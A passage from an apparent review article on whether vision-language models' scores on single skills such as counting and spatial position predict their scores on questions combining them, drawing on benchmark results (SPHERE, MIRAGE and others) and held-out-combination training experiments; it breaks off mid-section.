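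Okawa and colleagues saw a similar jump in image generators they trained on simple shapes. The training images did not include small blue triangles, and the ability to draw them appeared late and suddenly, mainly because the models were slow to learn colour. The jump was also partly due to the scoring, which multiplied the probabilities that shape, size and colour were right. When they scored the three separately and added the results, progress looked smooth.

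Dziri and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding from the same arithmetic that transformers may be inherently limited on tasks with many steps. Later work on text models has weakened this conclusion considerably. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy over t steps is pᵗ only if each step has the same accuracy p, independent of the other steps, and the model never corrects itself. They gave models a list of words with number values and had them keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and fell faster when the researchers planted errors in the earlier answers. But recent models that reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

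Other studies found that models do much better on long tasks than the product suggests. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested software agents on chains of 20 linked subtasks. The agents completed the chains 33 percentage points more often than the product of the separate success rates would imply. One reason is that successes tend to occur together. Another is that the grading checks only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on, so an agent can pass without doing everything. The same could happen with a composite question about a picture if the tester overestimates what the question requires. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that takes several votes on each step and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only a few words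 in a long text are critical decisions, so n is much smaller than it looks, although they based this argument on other people's results and did not fit it to any one task.

Models can't be relied on to correct themselves, though. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and the agents usually ignored it. The study covered only failures, so we cannot tell from it how often agents recover. For a VLM, the product of the single-skill accuracies is best treated as a reference point. Extra uses of a skill lower the expected combined accuracy relative to that product, while overlapping errors, errors that cancel out and self-correction raise it.

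### Looking only at questions whose parts are right

Press and colleagues avoided the independence assumption in their 2022 test of GPT-3 models. They took the questions whose parts a model had all answered correctly, and measured the share of these on which it got the whole wrong:

conditional gap = 1 − P(whole right | all parts right).

Averages can hide what this measure reveals. Here are two invented models with identical scores on 100 matched items:

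| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting right | 80 | 80 |
| Position right | 70 | 70 |
| Composite right | 50 | 50 |
| Average single-skill score minus composite | 25 | 25 |
| Product baseline minus composite | 6 | 6 |
| Both parts right | 56 | 70 |
| Both parts and composite right | 50 | 45 |
| Conditional gap | 11% | 36% |

Only the item-by-item comparison distinguishes the two models. Model A seldom fails a combined question when it answers both of the single-skill questions correctly. Model B fails more than a third of such combined questions, and it gets 5 others right despite answering a single-skill question incorrectly.

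Alazraki and colleagues use the same data but subtract composite accuracy from the share of items where the model gets both parts right. This gives 6 points for Model A and 20 for Model B. They call this difference the "compositionality gap". Press and colleagues use the same name for their conditional measure, so figures with that label are not always comparable. Other baselines include Ontalvilla and colleagues' two-call procedure and, in caption tests, a model's accuracy when it checks one part alone.

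The conditional measure can also show that combining skills caused no extra errors. *One Word, Different Action* (2026) tested whether language models choose the right robot action, and all four models did worse on combined instructions than on their parts. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on every group of combined tasks for which it had got all the parts right, so its lower composite score came from failures on the parts.

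Guessing also distorts this measure. A model that can answer 80% of the count questions and 40% of the position questions without guessing will score 70% on position if those questions have two options. It gets both parts right on 56 items in 100, but only 32 of these without guessing. If it combines the two skills perfectly and the composites are open-ended, it gets those 32 right and fails the other 24. This gives a conditional gap of 43% (24 of 56) with no failure to combine skills. Asking about each part several times, or in opposite pairs, would remove many of the correct guesses.

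Models are also hard to compare fairly because each one gets all the parts right on a different set of items. Suppose a strong model gets all the parts right on 90 items and the composite right on 72 of those, while a weak model gets all the parts right on 50 items and the composite right on 45 of those. The strong model has the larger conditional gap, 20% against 10%, probably because its 90 items include difficult pictures on which the weak model got at least one part wrong. A tester can compare the two on the items where both got every part right, but that sample is smaller and easier.

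### Predicting a score and predicting a ranking

People who say that single-skill accuracy predicts composite accuracy may mean that it tells them roughly what a model will score, or that it tells them which of several models will score higher. Either can be true without the other. In this invented example, all figures are percentages:

| Model | Product baseline | Composite score in test 1 | Composite score in test 2 |
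|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 74 |
| Q | 78 | 58 | 76 |
| R | 76 | 56 | 78 |
| S | 74 | 54 | 80 |

In test 1, the baseline ranks the models correctly, with a correlation of 1, but overestimates each model's score by 20 points. It could be used to choose between models, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough to use. In test 2, the baseline is off by only 4 points on average but ranks the models in reverse order. A study should therefore report both the typical size of the error and how well the predicted ranking matches the actual one.

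If the models range from very small to very large, scores on almost any two tests will correlate highly, because larger models do better at most things. A more demanding check is whether counting and position scores predict the composite score better than scores on an unrelated skill do, such as reading text in images. It also helps to compare models of similar strength.

The predicted ranking of two models can depend on whether we average or multiply their single-skill scores. A model that scores 95% on one skill and 57% on the other has a higher average than a model that scores 75% on both (76% against 75%), but a lower product (54% against 56%). The more balanced model is more likely to do better on tasks that need both skills.

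Evidence from text models suggests that rankings are least reliable where single-skill scores are close. Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini almost matched the larger GPT-4o on separate maths problems but fell much further below the product baseline on chained ones. Across the four model families they compared, the cheaper version's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large. Rankings can even reverse between training checkpoints of a single model. When they trained Gemma2 27B on solutions to the separate problems, both scores rose for the first 100 steps, but by step 400 accuracy had risen further on separate problems and dropped on chained ones.

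Predicting which tasks a given model will find hard is a separate problem from ranking models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* compares 18 kinds of two-step task, such as translating a word's opposite and finding the capital of a landmark's country. Across these tasks, the share of items on which one small model, Llama 3 (3B), got every part right did not correlate with the share on which it also got the whole right (r² = 0.00). With tasks this varied, a model may have memorised some combined answers and have to work out others. Combinations of counting, position and size are more alike, so single-skill scores might better predict which of them a model will find hard, but success in ranking models would not be evidence of this.

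## Benchmarks that score skills apart and together

The SPHERE and MIRAGE benchmarks test counting and position separately and together, so their published scores can show how well the product baseline works for real models. Neither study reports correlations or product baselines, so those below are new calculations from these scores.

### SPHERE

Of SPHERE's 2,285 questions, 958 test a single skill (position, counting, distance or size) and 526 test a pair (position with counting, distance with counting, or distance with size). The other 801 involve reasoning about hidden or movable objects. On these, giving models the answer to a simpler question first did not always help. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 model versions, from open models with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each question five times and told the models to answer directly, so the scores measure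 performance without written reasoning.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best single-skill average, 78.2%, and GPT-4o had the best two-skill average, 58.6%. Average accuracy across the 20 models fell by about 24 points, from 65.7% on single skills to 42.1% on pairs, while people's accuracy fell by about 3 points, from 95.4% to 92.5%.

Models that did better on single skills usually did better on pairs of skills. The correlation between the two averages is about 0.87, and a straight line fitted to the 20 models predicts each one's two-skill average with a typical error of about 4 points. The fitted line could therefore give a decent estimate for a new model, but using its single-skill average as the estimate would be far too optimistic.

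Much of the correlation comes from the strongest and weakest models. Among the 11 models with single-skill averages between 61% and 70%, the correlation is 0.39, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first on single skills but fourth on pairs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of SpaceMantis, which averaged 7.3 points lower than SpatialBot on single skills but 1.2 points higher on pairs.

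The 24-point drop looks less surprising next to the product baseline. These are the scores for position and counting, in percentages:

| | Position | Counting | Product baseline | Both together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.7 | 76.6 | 54.9 | 54.4 | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 60.2 | 76.1 | 45.8 | 53.3 | +7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 63.7 | 81.1 | 51.7 | 51.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.6 | 82.1 | 56.3 | 50.3 | −6.0 |
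| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 62.8 | 80.6 | 50.6 | 37.3 | −13.3 |
| Average of all 20 models | 59.2 | 69.1 | 41.2 | 40.6 | −0.6 |
| People | 90.4 | 98.0 | 88.6 | 95.6 | +7.0 |

The average model scored 23.5 points lower on the combined questions than on the two single skills. Multiplying the two single-skill accuracies predicts nearly the same drop, 22.9 points. When distance is combined with counting, accuracy is also close to the product, on average about 2 points below it.

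Individual models vary more, but SPHERE has only 169 questions that combine position and counting, so the difference between a model's score and its baseline has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. Only two of the 20 models, the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2-VL, fall outside that margin, and both score below their baselines. (Their combined scores seem to be swapped in one of the study's tables, but both fall short by more than 9 points whichever order is right.) Qwen2-VL doesn't seem to be bad at combining skills in general, since the 72B version scored 69.3% on distance with size, the best of any model.

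The agreement with the product baseline is partly luck, because the combined questions have the easier mix of viewpoints. On questions from the camera's viewpoint alone, the average shortfall grows to about 3 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 55.2% against a baseline of 68.3%.

Correcting for guesses has a larger effect, in the other direction. GPT-4o got 79.5% of the camera-viewpoint position questions right. These have two options, so if all its wrong answers were blind guesses, about as many guesses would have been right, which leaves only 59% answered correctly without guessing. Multiplying this by its counting score gives a baseline of 45%, but it scored 62.9% on the combined questions. That is above 59%, the highest score the correction allows even if errors on the two skills overlap completely. Some combined questions may have been answerable without judging every position correctly,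 or the position questions may have been harder in some other way. Telling these explanations apart would require both kinds of question about the same pictures.

The relevant skills also don't appear to predict combined accuracy better than irrelevant ones do. Across the 20 models, the product of the position and counting scores correlates at 0.82 with the score on questions that combine them. The score for judging size, which those questions don't require, also correlates at 0.82. SPHERE's single-skill scores may therefore predict its combined scores mainly because some models are better at everything.

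The strangest results were on distance combined with size, where half of the models scored below the 44.3% expected from random guessing. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 75.2% on distance and 86.9% on size, but 49.7% on the two combined. Zhang and colleagues attribute such results to models judging size by how much of the picture an object fills, which is a weakness in one skill rather than in combining two.

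### How much a change of format can matter

SPHERE's position questions are multiple choice, while its questions that combine position with counting are open-ended. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in format by asking the same 1,400 questions about spatial layout both ways. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 54.3% on multiple choice to 40.9% on open-ended questions, and human accuracy fell further, from 87.6% to 64.9%.

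The questions required the same skills in both formats, yet accuracy fell by 13 points for the model and 23 for people. Lucky guesses explain some of this drop. Graders may also reject correct open-ended answers because of their phrasing, though that matters less when the answer is a number, as in SPHERE. Still, a change of format can evidently lower accuracy by about as much as the difference between SPHERE's single-skill and two-skill averages.

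### MIRAGE

MIRAGE, by Liu and colleagues, has 680 counting questions, 754 on spatial relations and 276 that combine the two. Seven models answered all of them. All figures are percentages:

| | Counting | Relation | Product baseline | Combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 56.6 | 85.3 | 48.3 | 36.9 | −11.4 |
| InternVL3 (78B) | 55.2 | 82.6 | 45.6 | 36.1 | −9.5 |
| Kimi-thinking-preview | 49.8 | 82.6 | 41.2 | 34.2 | −7.0 |
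| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 48.0 | 81.5 | 39.1 | 30.0 | −9.2 |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 44.2 | 75.3 | 33.3 | 29.2 | −4.1 |
| Kimi-latest | 43.9 | 71.3 | 31.3 | 28.8 | −2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 38.3 | 74.5 | 28.5 | 23.8 | −4.7 |

All seven models fall below the product baseline, by an average of 7 points. Relation questions have six possible answers, so guessing matters less than in SPHERE. If we correct for guessing, the average shortfall is about 5 points, and Kimi-latest no longer falls short.

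Liu and colleagues write that the largest models score about 20 points lower on combined questions than on relation questions. In their table, that drop is 48 points for Qwen2.5-VL 72B and 46 for InternVL3 78B. The drop from counting to combined questions is about 20 points, so they may have named the wrong task.

The seven models rank in the same order on counting as on the combined questions. Each model's combined score is between 62% and 69% of its counting score, and multiplying every counting score by 0.65 gives all seven combined scores to within 2 points. The relation score adds almost nothing to this prediction, probably because all the models were fairly good at relations and their scores varied less. The sample is small, with seven models from three developers, and the 0.65 comes from the same results it predicts.

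The correlation also does not mean that better counting leads to better combined answers. When Liu and colleagues gave InternVL3 8B a worked example of each task, its counting score rose from 42.7% to 47.4%, but its combined score fell from 29.2% to 28.5%. If the combined score had stayed at the same fraction of the counting score, it would have risen by about 3 points. With 276 combined questions, a difference that small could be due to chance.

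MIRAGE's relation questions are also easier than the position judgements in its combined questions. For example, a model can answer "Where is the broccoli in the picture?" from the broccoli's place in the frame. The combined questions usually require comparing several objects with a landmark, as in "How many pans are on the left side of the kettle?" Some require more than counting and position. To answer how many of the cars under a tanker truck are not blue sedans, a model must also recognise colours and types of car and handle negation.

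These extra demands could explain the whole shortfall. Suppose that the typical combined question requires three correct position judgements instead of one. If Qwen2.5-VL 72B makes each with its relation accuracy of 85.3%, and errors are independent, its baseline falls from 48% to

0.566 × 0.853³ ≈ 0.35,

which is slightly less than the 36.9% it scored. Nobody has measured how many judgements the questions really require, so this shows only that the gap might not come from combining skills.

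Qwen2.5-VL 72B matches its product baseline on SPHERE's questions that combine position and counting, but falls 11 points below it on MIRAGE. We therefore can't expect a model's composition gap on one benchmark to appear on another.

Liu and colleagues also describe errors that look like real failures to combine skills. When a question asks only about the objects in front of a certain child, for instance, they find that models often ignore the restriction and give roughly the total. They don't say how common this is. They also flipped the pictures, and InternVL3 8B's combined accuracy fell from 30.9% to 24.8%. They take this as evidence that the model relies on familiar arrangements, but a horizontal flip swaps left and right, so some correct answers would have been marked wrong unless the team changed the answer key to match.

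### Counting one kind of shape or several

Guo and colleagues tested eight models on VLMCountBench, with 200 questions each for pictures containing one, two and three types of shape. The score is the share of individual counts that are right. Multiplication therefore predicts no drop, since a model that counted triangles as well among circles as alone would keep the same score.

Average accuracy fell from 45% with one type of shape to 40% with two and 31% with three. The best model, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, went from 60% to 56% and then 45%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58% with one type to 30% with three. According to the study's abstract, VLMs "count reliably" when there is only one type, but the best model got two in five of those counts wrong. That model's errors were usually small, averaging 4% of the true number with one type of shape and 7% with three.

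Single-type accuracy predicts three-type accuracy fairly well across the eight models, with a correlation of 0.85. But pictures average about 10 shapes with one type, 21 with two and 32 with three, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from crowding.

In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to count up to nine magenta circles, then added other shapes to the same pictures. Average accuracy was 59% with the circles alone, 45% with one added shape, 40% with five and 38% with nine. The first added shape caused most of the drop, though it barely made the picture more crowded. Shapes more like the magenta circles lowered accuracy more. Small red stars lowered it by 14 points on average, and large red circles by 23.

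This could explain part of the gap on questions about counting and position. In "How many apples are to the left of the box?", the box and the apples on its right are distractions. A model may do worse because the picture contains things it must leave out of the count, even if it can tell left from right. This problem also arises when the question doesn't involve position, though one could argue that choosing what to count is part of combining the two skills.

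But distraction doesn't affect every model. InternVL3 8B did slightly better with the extra shapes, gaining 6 points when there were nine of them. It still scored 15 points lower on MIRAGE's combined questions than on its counting questions, so this kind of distraction is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

Guo and colleagues also tried telling models to count one type of shape at a time, and report that accuracy fell sharply, from 60% to 35% for the Qwen model. But the scores they give for the original instructions are identical to those for pictures with only one type of shape. If the new instructions were used on pictures with several types, where they would make sense, the comparison is unfair, because some of the drop would have happened with the original instructions too.

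### When the single skills are weak

A model that is bad at individual skills can be expected to score low on tasks that combine them. In *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (2025), Chae, Yoon and colleagues divided the reading of geometric diagrams into 36 skills that they considered indivisible, such as comparing angles or seeing whether two lines are parallel. Their Atomic Visual Skills Dataset has 13,188 problems. The researchers scored 99% on a sample of the computer-generated problems. On the whole dataset, GPT-4o scored 55%, OpenAI's o3 65% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%.

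They also built a small test of questions that each require several of these skills but no mathematical reasoning. The three models scored 78%, 83% and 80%, higher than on the single skills, but random guessing gets 50% on this test. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 56%, 66% and 60%, which for GPT-4o and o3 is almost the same as their single-skill averages.

This is far more than multiplying those averages would predict. A model with a 65% chance of getting each of three skills right would answer a question requiring all three only 27% of the time. But difficulty varied widely among the 36 skills. Most models were good at recognising shapes and reading text, and poor at judging angles and whether lines touch at a tangent. The composite questions may rely mostly on the easier skills, or offer ways to avoid the harder ones. To predict accuracy on a question that requires three skills,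 a tester therefore needs the scores for those three rather than an average over all 36.

A skill score can also depend on how the pictures look. Chae and colleagues generated problems in a plain textbook style, and others of the same kind with varied textures and artistic styles. GPT-4o scored 55% on the plain problems and 43% on the styled ones, o3 scored 62% and 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72% and 64%. If a tester used plain diagrams for single skills and photographs for combined ones, a drop of 8 to 12 points could come from the change of style alone.

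### Estimating the effect of each skill

A tester can label the skills that existing questions require and estimate statistically how each skill affects accuracy, instead of writing separate questions for each skill. Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, using 701 questions from school exams in Zambia and India. Three people labelled each question with one or more of ten skills, and only labels chosen by at least two of them were kept. The questions are mostly puzzles about shapes and patterns, with four options and very little text.

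By early 2026 the team had tested 45 models. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 78%, and the weakest models did no better than guessing. The team then estimated how accuracy changed when a question required a given skill, allowing for differences between models, exams and types of task:

| Skill | Estimated change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Scaling | +5 |
| Counting | +1.4 |
| Layering; reconfiguring shapes | about −3.5 each |
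| Shading and line type; shape and form | −4.5 each |
| Rotation | −5 |
| Reflection | −5.8 |
| Folding | −9 |

A positive number means that models did slightly better on counting questions than on otherwise similar ones that didn't require counting, not that having to count makes a question easier. Many of the 45 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so requiring a skill can't lower their scores much further. The estimates therefore probably understate how much folding or rotation affects the better models.

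Estimates like these could help predict how hard a new combination will be. If rotation lowers accuracy by 5 points and shading by 4.5, the simplest prediction is that accuracy will be 9.5 points lower on a question with both than on one with neither. To find out whether combining them adds further difficulty, Huti and colleagues would also need to estimate an interaction, which is the change in accuracy beyond the sum of the separate effects. They don't report any interactions. Some would be hard to interpret because a question gets both the rotation and reflection labels if either operation could solve it, so a question with two labels may need only one skill.

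Longer sequences of operations may be harder for models. Most of the leading models did worst on questions that show a process, such as folding and punching a sheet of paper, and ask for the result. The team suggests this could be because these questions require several transformations in a row. But they also contain more folding, the hardest single skill, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

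### Results from newer models

The strongest models in SPHERE and MIRAGE date from 2024 and 2025, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest because later models do much better on similar questions. *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports results on 3DSRBench, a test of three-dimensional spatial understanding. GPT-4o scored 59.6% on questions about location and 39.0% on those about several objects, while GPT-5 scored 79.5% and 60.6%. Both scores rose by about 20 points, so the gap between them hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet less evenly, by 10 points on location and 16 on several objects. The questions about several objects are not simply location questions combined, so these figures can't show whether the models got better at combining skills.

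GPT-5.4 seems to struggle at least as much with one skill, spatial relations, as with combining several. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that it scored 80.0% on counting, 42.9% on spatial relations and 50.0% on "multi-hop" questions, which require several steps of reasoning. People scored 100%, 88.6% and 63.3%. The model was 46 points behind people on spatial relations but only 13 points behind on multi-hop questions, which people also found hard. Judging by the percentages, each task has only 30 to 40 questions, so the scores are rough.

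Counting scores vary widely from test to test. In *SPHINX* (2025), a set of computer-generated visual puzzles, GPT-5 got 36.6% of the counting questions right, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 40.2%. These puzzles are evidently much harder than the counting questions on which GPT-5.4 scored 80%. A developer who wants to predict combined accuracy from a counting score therefore needs to know which kind of counting the combined task requires.

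It also matters whether models that score well on one skill tend to score well on others. In SPHERE, the counting and size scores have a correlation of 0.76, so it is hard to separate the effect of any one skill from general ability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialTree*, tested 27 spatial abilities and found that scores on basic perception, such as judging distance, size or orientation, were largely independent of one another, while scores on more complex abilities were strongly correlated. They take this as a sign that complex abilities depend on the basic ones. But the complex tasks may also share something that the basic ones lack, such as a need for careful reasoning. A model's score on one complex task would then predict its score on another better than its perception scores would.

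All these studies compare scores on different sets of questions. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) criticises SpaCE-10, a benchmark of ten basic abilities and eight combinations of them, for this too. SpaCE-10 reports the two levels separately, so it can't show whether a model that gets a combined question right also gets its parts right.

Rim and colleagues instead asked all their questions about the same scenes. Each scene is a stack of identical objects, such as boxes, some of them hidden, and the main task is to count them all. Nine other questions cover parts of the problem, including the number of columns, visible boxes and visible boxes that rest on a hidden one. The top models often got the total right but the supporting questions wrong. People's answers were much more consistent with one another.

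A composite question can therefore be easier for a model than its supposed parts, which the product baseline doesn't allow for. The models may be using a different method from people, since one can count a stack without working out how many columns it has, or they may be guessing well from the stack's overall size. In either case, a tester going by the low scores on the supporting questions would have underestimated the models on the main one.

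*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* found the opposite pattern in eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models saw a grid of up to eight cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. They had to choose a set of items that stayed within budget and met the other rules. Gemma 3 27B read every fact correctly when shown one card at a time, but with eight cards it chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time.

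The researchers also checked the facts and the final choice on the same grids. Qwen2.5-VL 3B read everything correctly on 362 of the 400 eight-card grids, but chose a valid set on only 5.8% of those. This conditional gap of 94% is far larger than the averages in SPHERE or MIRAGE would suggest. However, the task requires much more than combining two visual skills. The model has to add up costs and weights and check compatibility to find a valid set among the 56 ways to choose three cards from eight. When the researchers supplied the same facts as text, Gemma 3 27B still succeeded only 33.5% of the time, so misreading the picture does not explain most of its failures.

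The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a single skill. Qwen2.5-VL 7B found a valid set 95.25% of the time when only the rules on colour and type applied, 49.5% when only the budgets did and 29.75% when only compatibility did. The product of those scores is 14.0%, and the model scored 13.25% when all the rules applied. Its combined score is therefore close to what multiplying its scores on each group of rules predicts, but far below what its ability to read the facts would predict. The comparison with the product is imperfect because more sets are valid when fewer rules apply, which makes a lucky choice more likely.

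## Training experiments that hold combinations back

A benchmark score can't show whether a model was trained on a particular combination, but researchers who train a model themselves can control this. They remove every example that pairs two particular parts, keep plenty of examples of each part elsewhere, and then test the model on both familiar and held-out combinations. If the model does well only on the familiar ones, and the questions are otherwise alike, it probably fails on the others because they are new. Success on held-out combinations is also stronger evidence of generalisation than a benchmark score, because the model can't have memorised them from that training.

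Researchers hold combinations back only from the training they run themselves. Many of these experiments start from a network that others trained on web data, which may well have included the "new" combination.

### Early tests with CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues included such a test, called CLEVR-CoGenT, with their rendered shapes. In the training pictures, cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swapped the two sets of colours, so a model trained on red cylinders and blue cubes was tested on red cubes. Spheres came in all eight colours in both training and test pictures. The best model's accuracy on questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder fell from 85% to 51%, but its accuracy on spheres stayed about the same. On questions about material, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%.

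Shape was a reliable clue to colour in those training pictures, and the model seems to have used it. Material had no such link to shape, which probably explains the smaller drop. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* that the combinations were not fully held out. Johnson and colleagues had removed red cubes from the training pictures but not from the questions, so the training could include "Is there a red cube?", always with the answer "no".

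By 2019, several models were scoring 97% to 99% on CLEVR. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps the same kind of pictures but rearranges the questions. CLEVR has phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but it never puts such a phrase inside a comparison. CLOSURE includes this combination and six similar ones, with 3,600 test questions for each. It compares each result with the model's accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions.

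MAC, a network that examines the picture in several steps, lost 15% to 35% of its accuracy on six of the seven tests. On the simpler of the two comparison tests, it scored 65.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing "yes" or "no". Results also varied a lot between training runs. On one test MAC averaged 63.7%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, so the training data alone did not determine how well it generalised.

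Bahdanau and colleagues also tested modular networks, which use a separate small network for each operation and connect these modules in a different order for each question. Even when the researchers supplied the correct order of operations, an existing design got only 44.8% on questions that join two descriptions with "or", such as how many objects are either cubes or cylinders as big as the red object. Their own design, in which each module passes on a short list of numbers instead of a large grid of them, got 91.5%. Evidently the modules had to pass information on in a form that worked in any order, as well as perform their own operations.

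A few training examples of the new types helped, as they did with SCAN's "jump" commands. With 36 examples of each type in training, MAC's accuracy rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on the test where its scores had varied most, and from 65.3% to 80.7% on the simpler comparisons.

Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering*, used photographs and questions written by people. They held back pairings of a skill with a kind of object. For example, a model might learn to name the colours of many things and answer other questions about cars, but never train on the answer to "What color is the car?" A standard transformer got 62.8% of the held-out questions right. Extra training that encouraged it to represent skills and objects separately raised this to 64.3%, and two modular networks got about 57%. No model in the comparison had trained on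 the held-out questions, so we can't tell how many errors came from the new pairings and how many from questions that were hard anyway.

### How many pairings the training contains

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar combinations more directly. They made 29 versions of CLEVR, each leaving out one pair of attributes, such as rubber and cylinder, from both the pictures and the questions. They trained LXMERT, a transformer that handles images and text, on each version, which had 560,000 training questions. They then compared its accuracy on questions about the missing pair with its accuracy on ordinary questions, and called the difference the systematicity gap.

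Averaged over all the pairs, the gap levelled off at 5 to 6 points, and more training data did not close it. The gap was 6 to 8 points on a simpler test, in which each picture had one object and the question only asked whether that object had certain attributes, so crowded pictures and long questions were not the main problem.

The gap depended more on the number of different pairings in the training data. When two attributes had only six possible pairings, as with CLEVR's two materials and three shapes, the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. With 16 pairings (colour with material or size) or 24 (colour with shape), it was typically close to zero. To test whether colour was simply easier to combine than other attributes, the researchers ran another experiment with only colour and shape, varying the number of pairings from 4 to 24. The gap again shrank as the number of pairings rose.

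One explanation is that a model can treat a handful of pairings as separate things to memorise, but with many pairings it is more efficient to learn each attribute once. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe what this would look like inside a network. If each attribute adds its own vector, then

representation of a red cube = vector for red + vector for cube,

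and eight colours and three shapes require 11 vectors instead of 24. They prove that a network with this structure can generalise perfectly after seeing few combinations. Their experiments also found that a greater variety of combinations pushes networks towards this structure, while more data alone does not. CLIP seems to have it in part, since it did better than chance on their tests but still made errors.

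*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much variety a network needs. The researchers trained image generators from scratch on about 15,000 pictures of simple shapes, varying only the number of colours each shape appeared in. When each shape came in about two colours, the generators drew roughly 40% of the held-out combinations correctly. This rose to between 59% and 100% with four colours per shape, and to 100% with six or more.

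Other pairs of skills needed more of their combinations in training. When the training covered a quarter of the combinations of position and rotation, the generators drew only 5.6% of new combinations at the right angle, but with three quarters they drew them all correctly. The generators never combined shape and number well, and even at the highest coverage they got the shape right only 10.0% of the time. In most of these pictures the objects touched, so the scoring program counted them as a single object. The generators were also tested on drawing pictures, which is a different task from answering questions about them.

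Held-out combinations are not always hard. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tested models with questions about three sets of rendered pictures, at first training them on between 20% and 80% of the possible objects. On one set, Super-CLEVR, models handled new objects as well as familiar ones even when trained on only 20%. The researchers had to cut the share to between 1% and 10% to make the test difficult.

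More variety of one kind in the training data also doesn't make up for too little of another. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026), small CLIP-style models learned to apply left and right to new pairs of objects when trained on many kinds of object, but adding more spatial arrangements of the same objects had little effect. Network design matters too. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and concluded that standard designs lack the built-in structure needed for new combinations.

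### Colours and positions in three kinds of model

*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Wray and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP with ViLT, which processes the picture and caption together in one transformer, and Diffusion Classifier, which uses an image generator to classify pictures. The generator learns to remove noise from pictures with the help of a caption, so it can be tested by adding noise to a picture and seeing which caption helps most. The researchers gave all three models extra training on rendered shapes, with some combinations held back.

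In one test, each picture showed two objects, such as a yellow cube and a cyan cone, and the model had to choose the label that fitted one of them. The five options included "yellow cone" and "cyan cube", so the model had to work out which colour went with which shape. After extra training on some combinations, CLIP got 75.4% right on those familiar combinations and 23.4% on new ones, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It had scored 34.3% on the new combinations before the extra training, so the training made it worse at them. ViLT's accuracy fell much less, from 99.9% on familiar combinations to 83.5% on new ones. Diffusion Classifier did better on new combinations (73.0%) than on familiar ones (51.9%), which suggests that the two sets of pictures were not equally hard.

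All three models did poorly on left and right. CLIP fell from 72.2% on familiar combinations to 34.8% on new ones, Diffusion Classifier scored 34.7% and 38.3%, and ViLT scored barely above chance. In this version of the test, the wrong options included the correct shapes in the wrong arrangement. When the wrong options came only from the other held-out labels, the same CLIP model scored 94.1% on new combinations, presumably because it could often identify the answer from the shapes alone.

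The poor results on left and right only partly reflect a failure to generalise, because two of the models had not reliably learned the relation even for the pairs they were trained on. The training data also had little variety, with only four shapes and a few dozen pictures per label. When Pearson and colleagues prompted the generator to draw a cylinder to the right of a cone, it put the cylinder on the left, as in its training pictures.

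### ComPABench: two skills trained apart

These experiments hold back pairings of attributes, objects or phrases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, held back the pairing of two whole skills, which is closer to the question about apples left of a box. Their test set, ComPABench, has three main tasks:

- **Shape area:** the picture shows two to six shapes with their measurements, and the model gives the total area.
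- **Grid position:** the shapes lie on a grid, and the model gives the cell of the shape nearest to a target shape.
- **Composite:** the model finds the shape nearest to the target and gives the combined area of the two.

Each task also has a text version, which describes the shapes in words. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 4,000 examples of each single skill and no composites. They then tested the models on 500 questions per task.

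They compared two methods of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a question with a worked solution and learns to reproduce the solution one token at a time. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the solution | question, solution so far),

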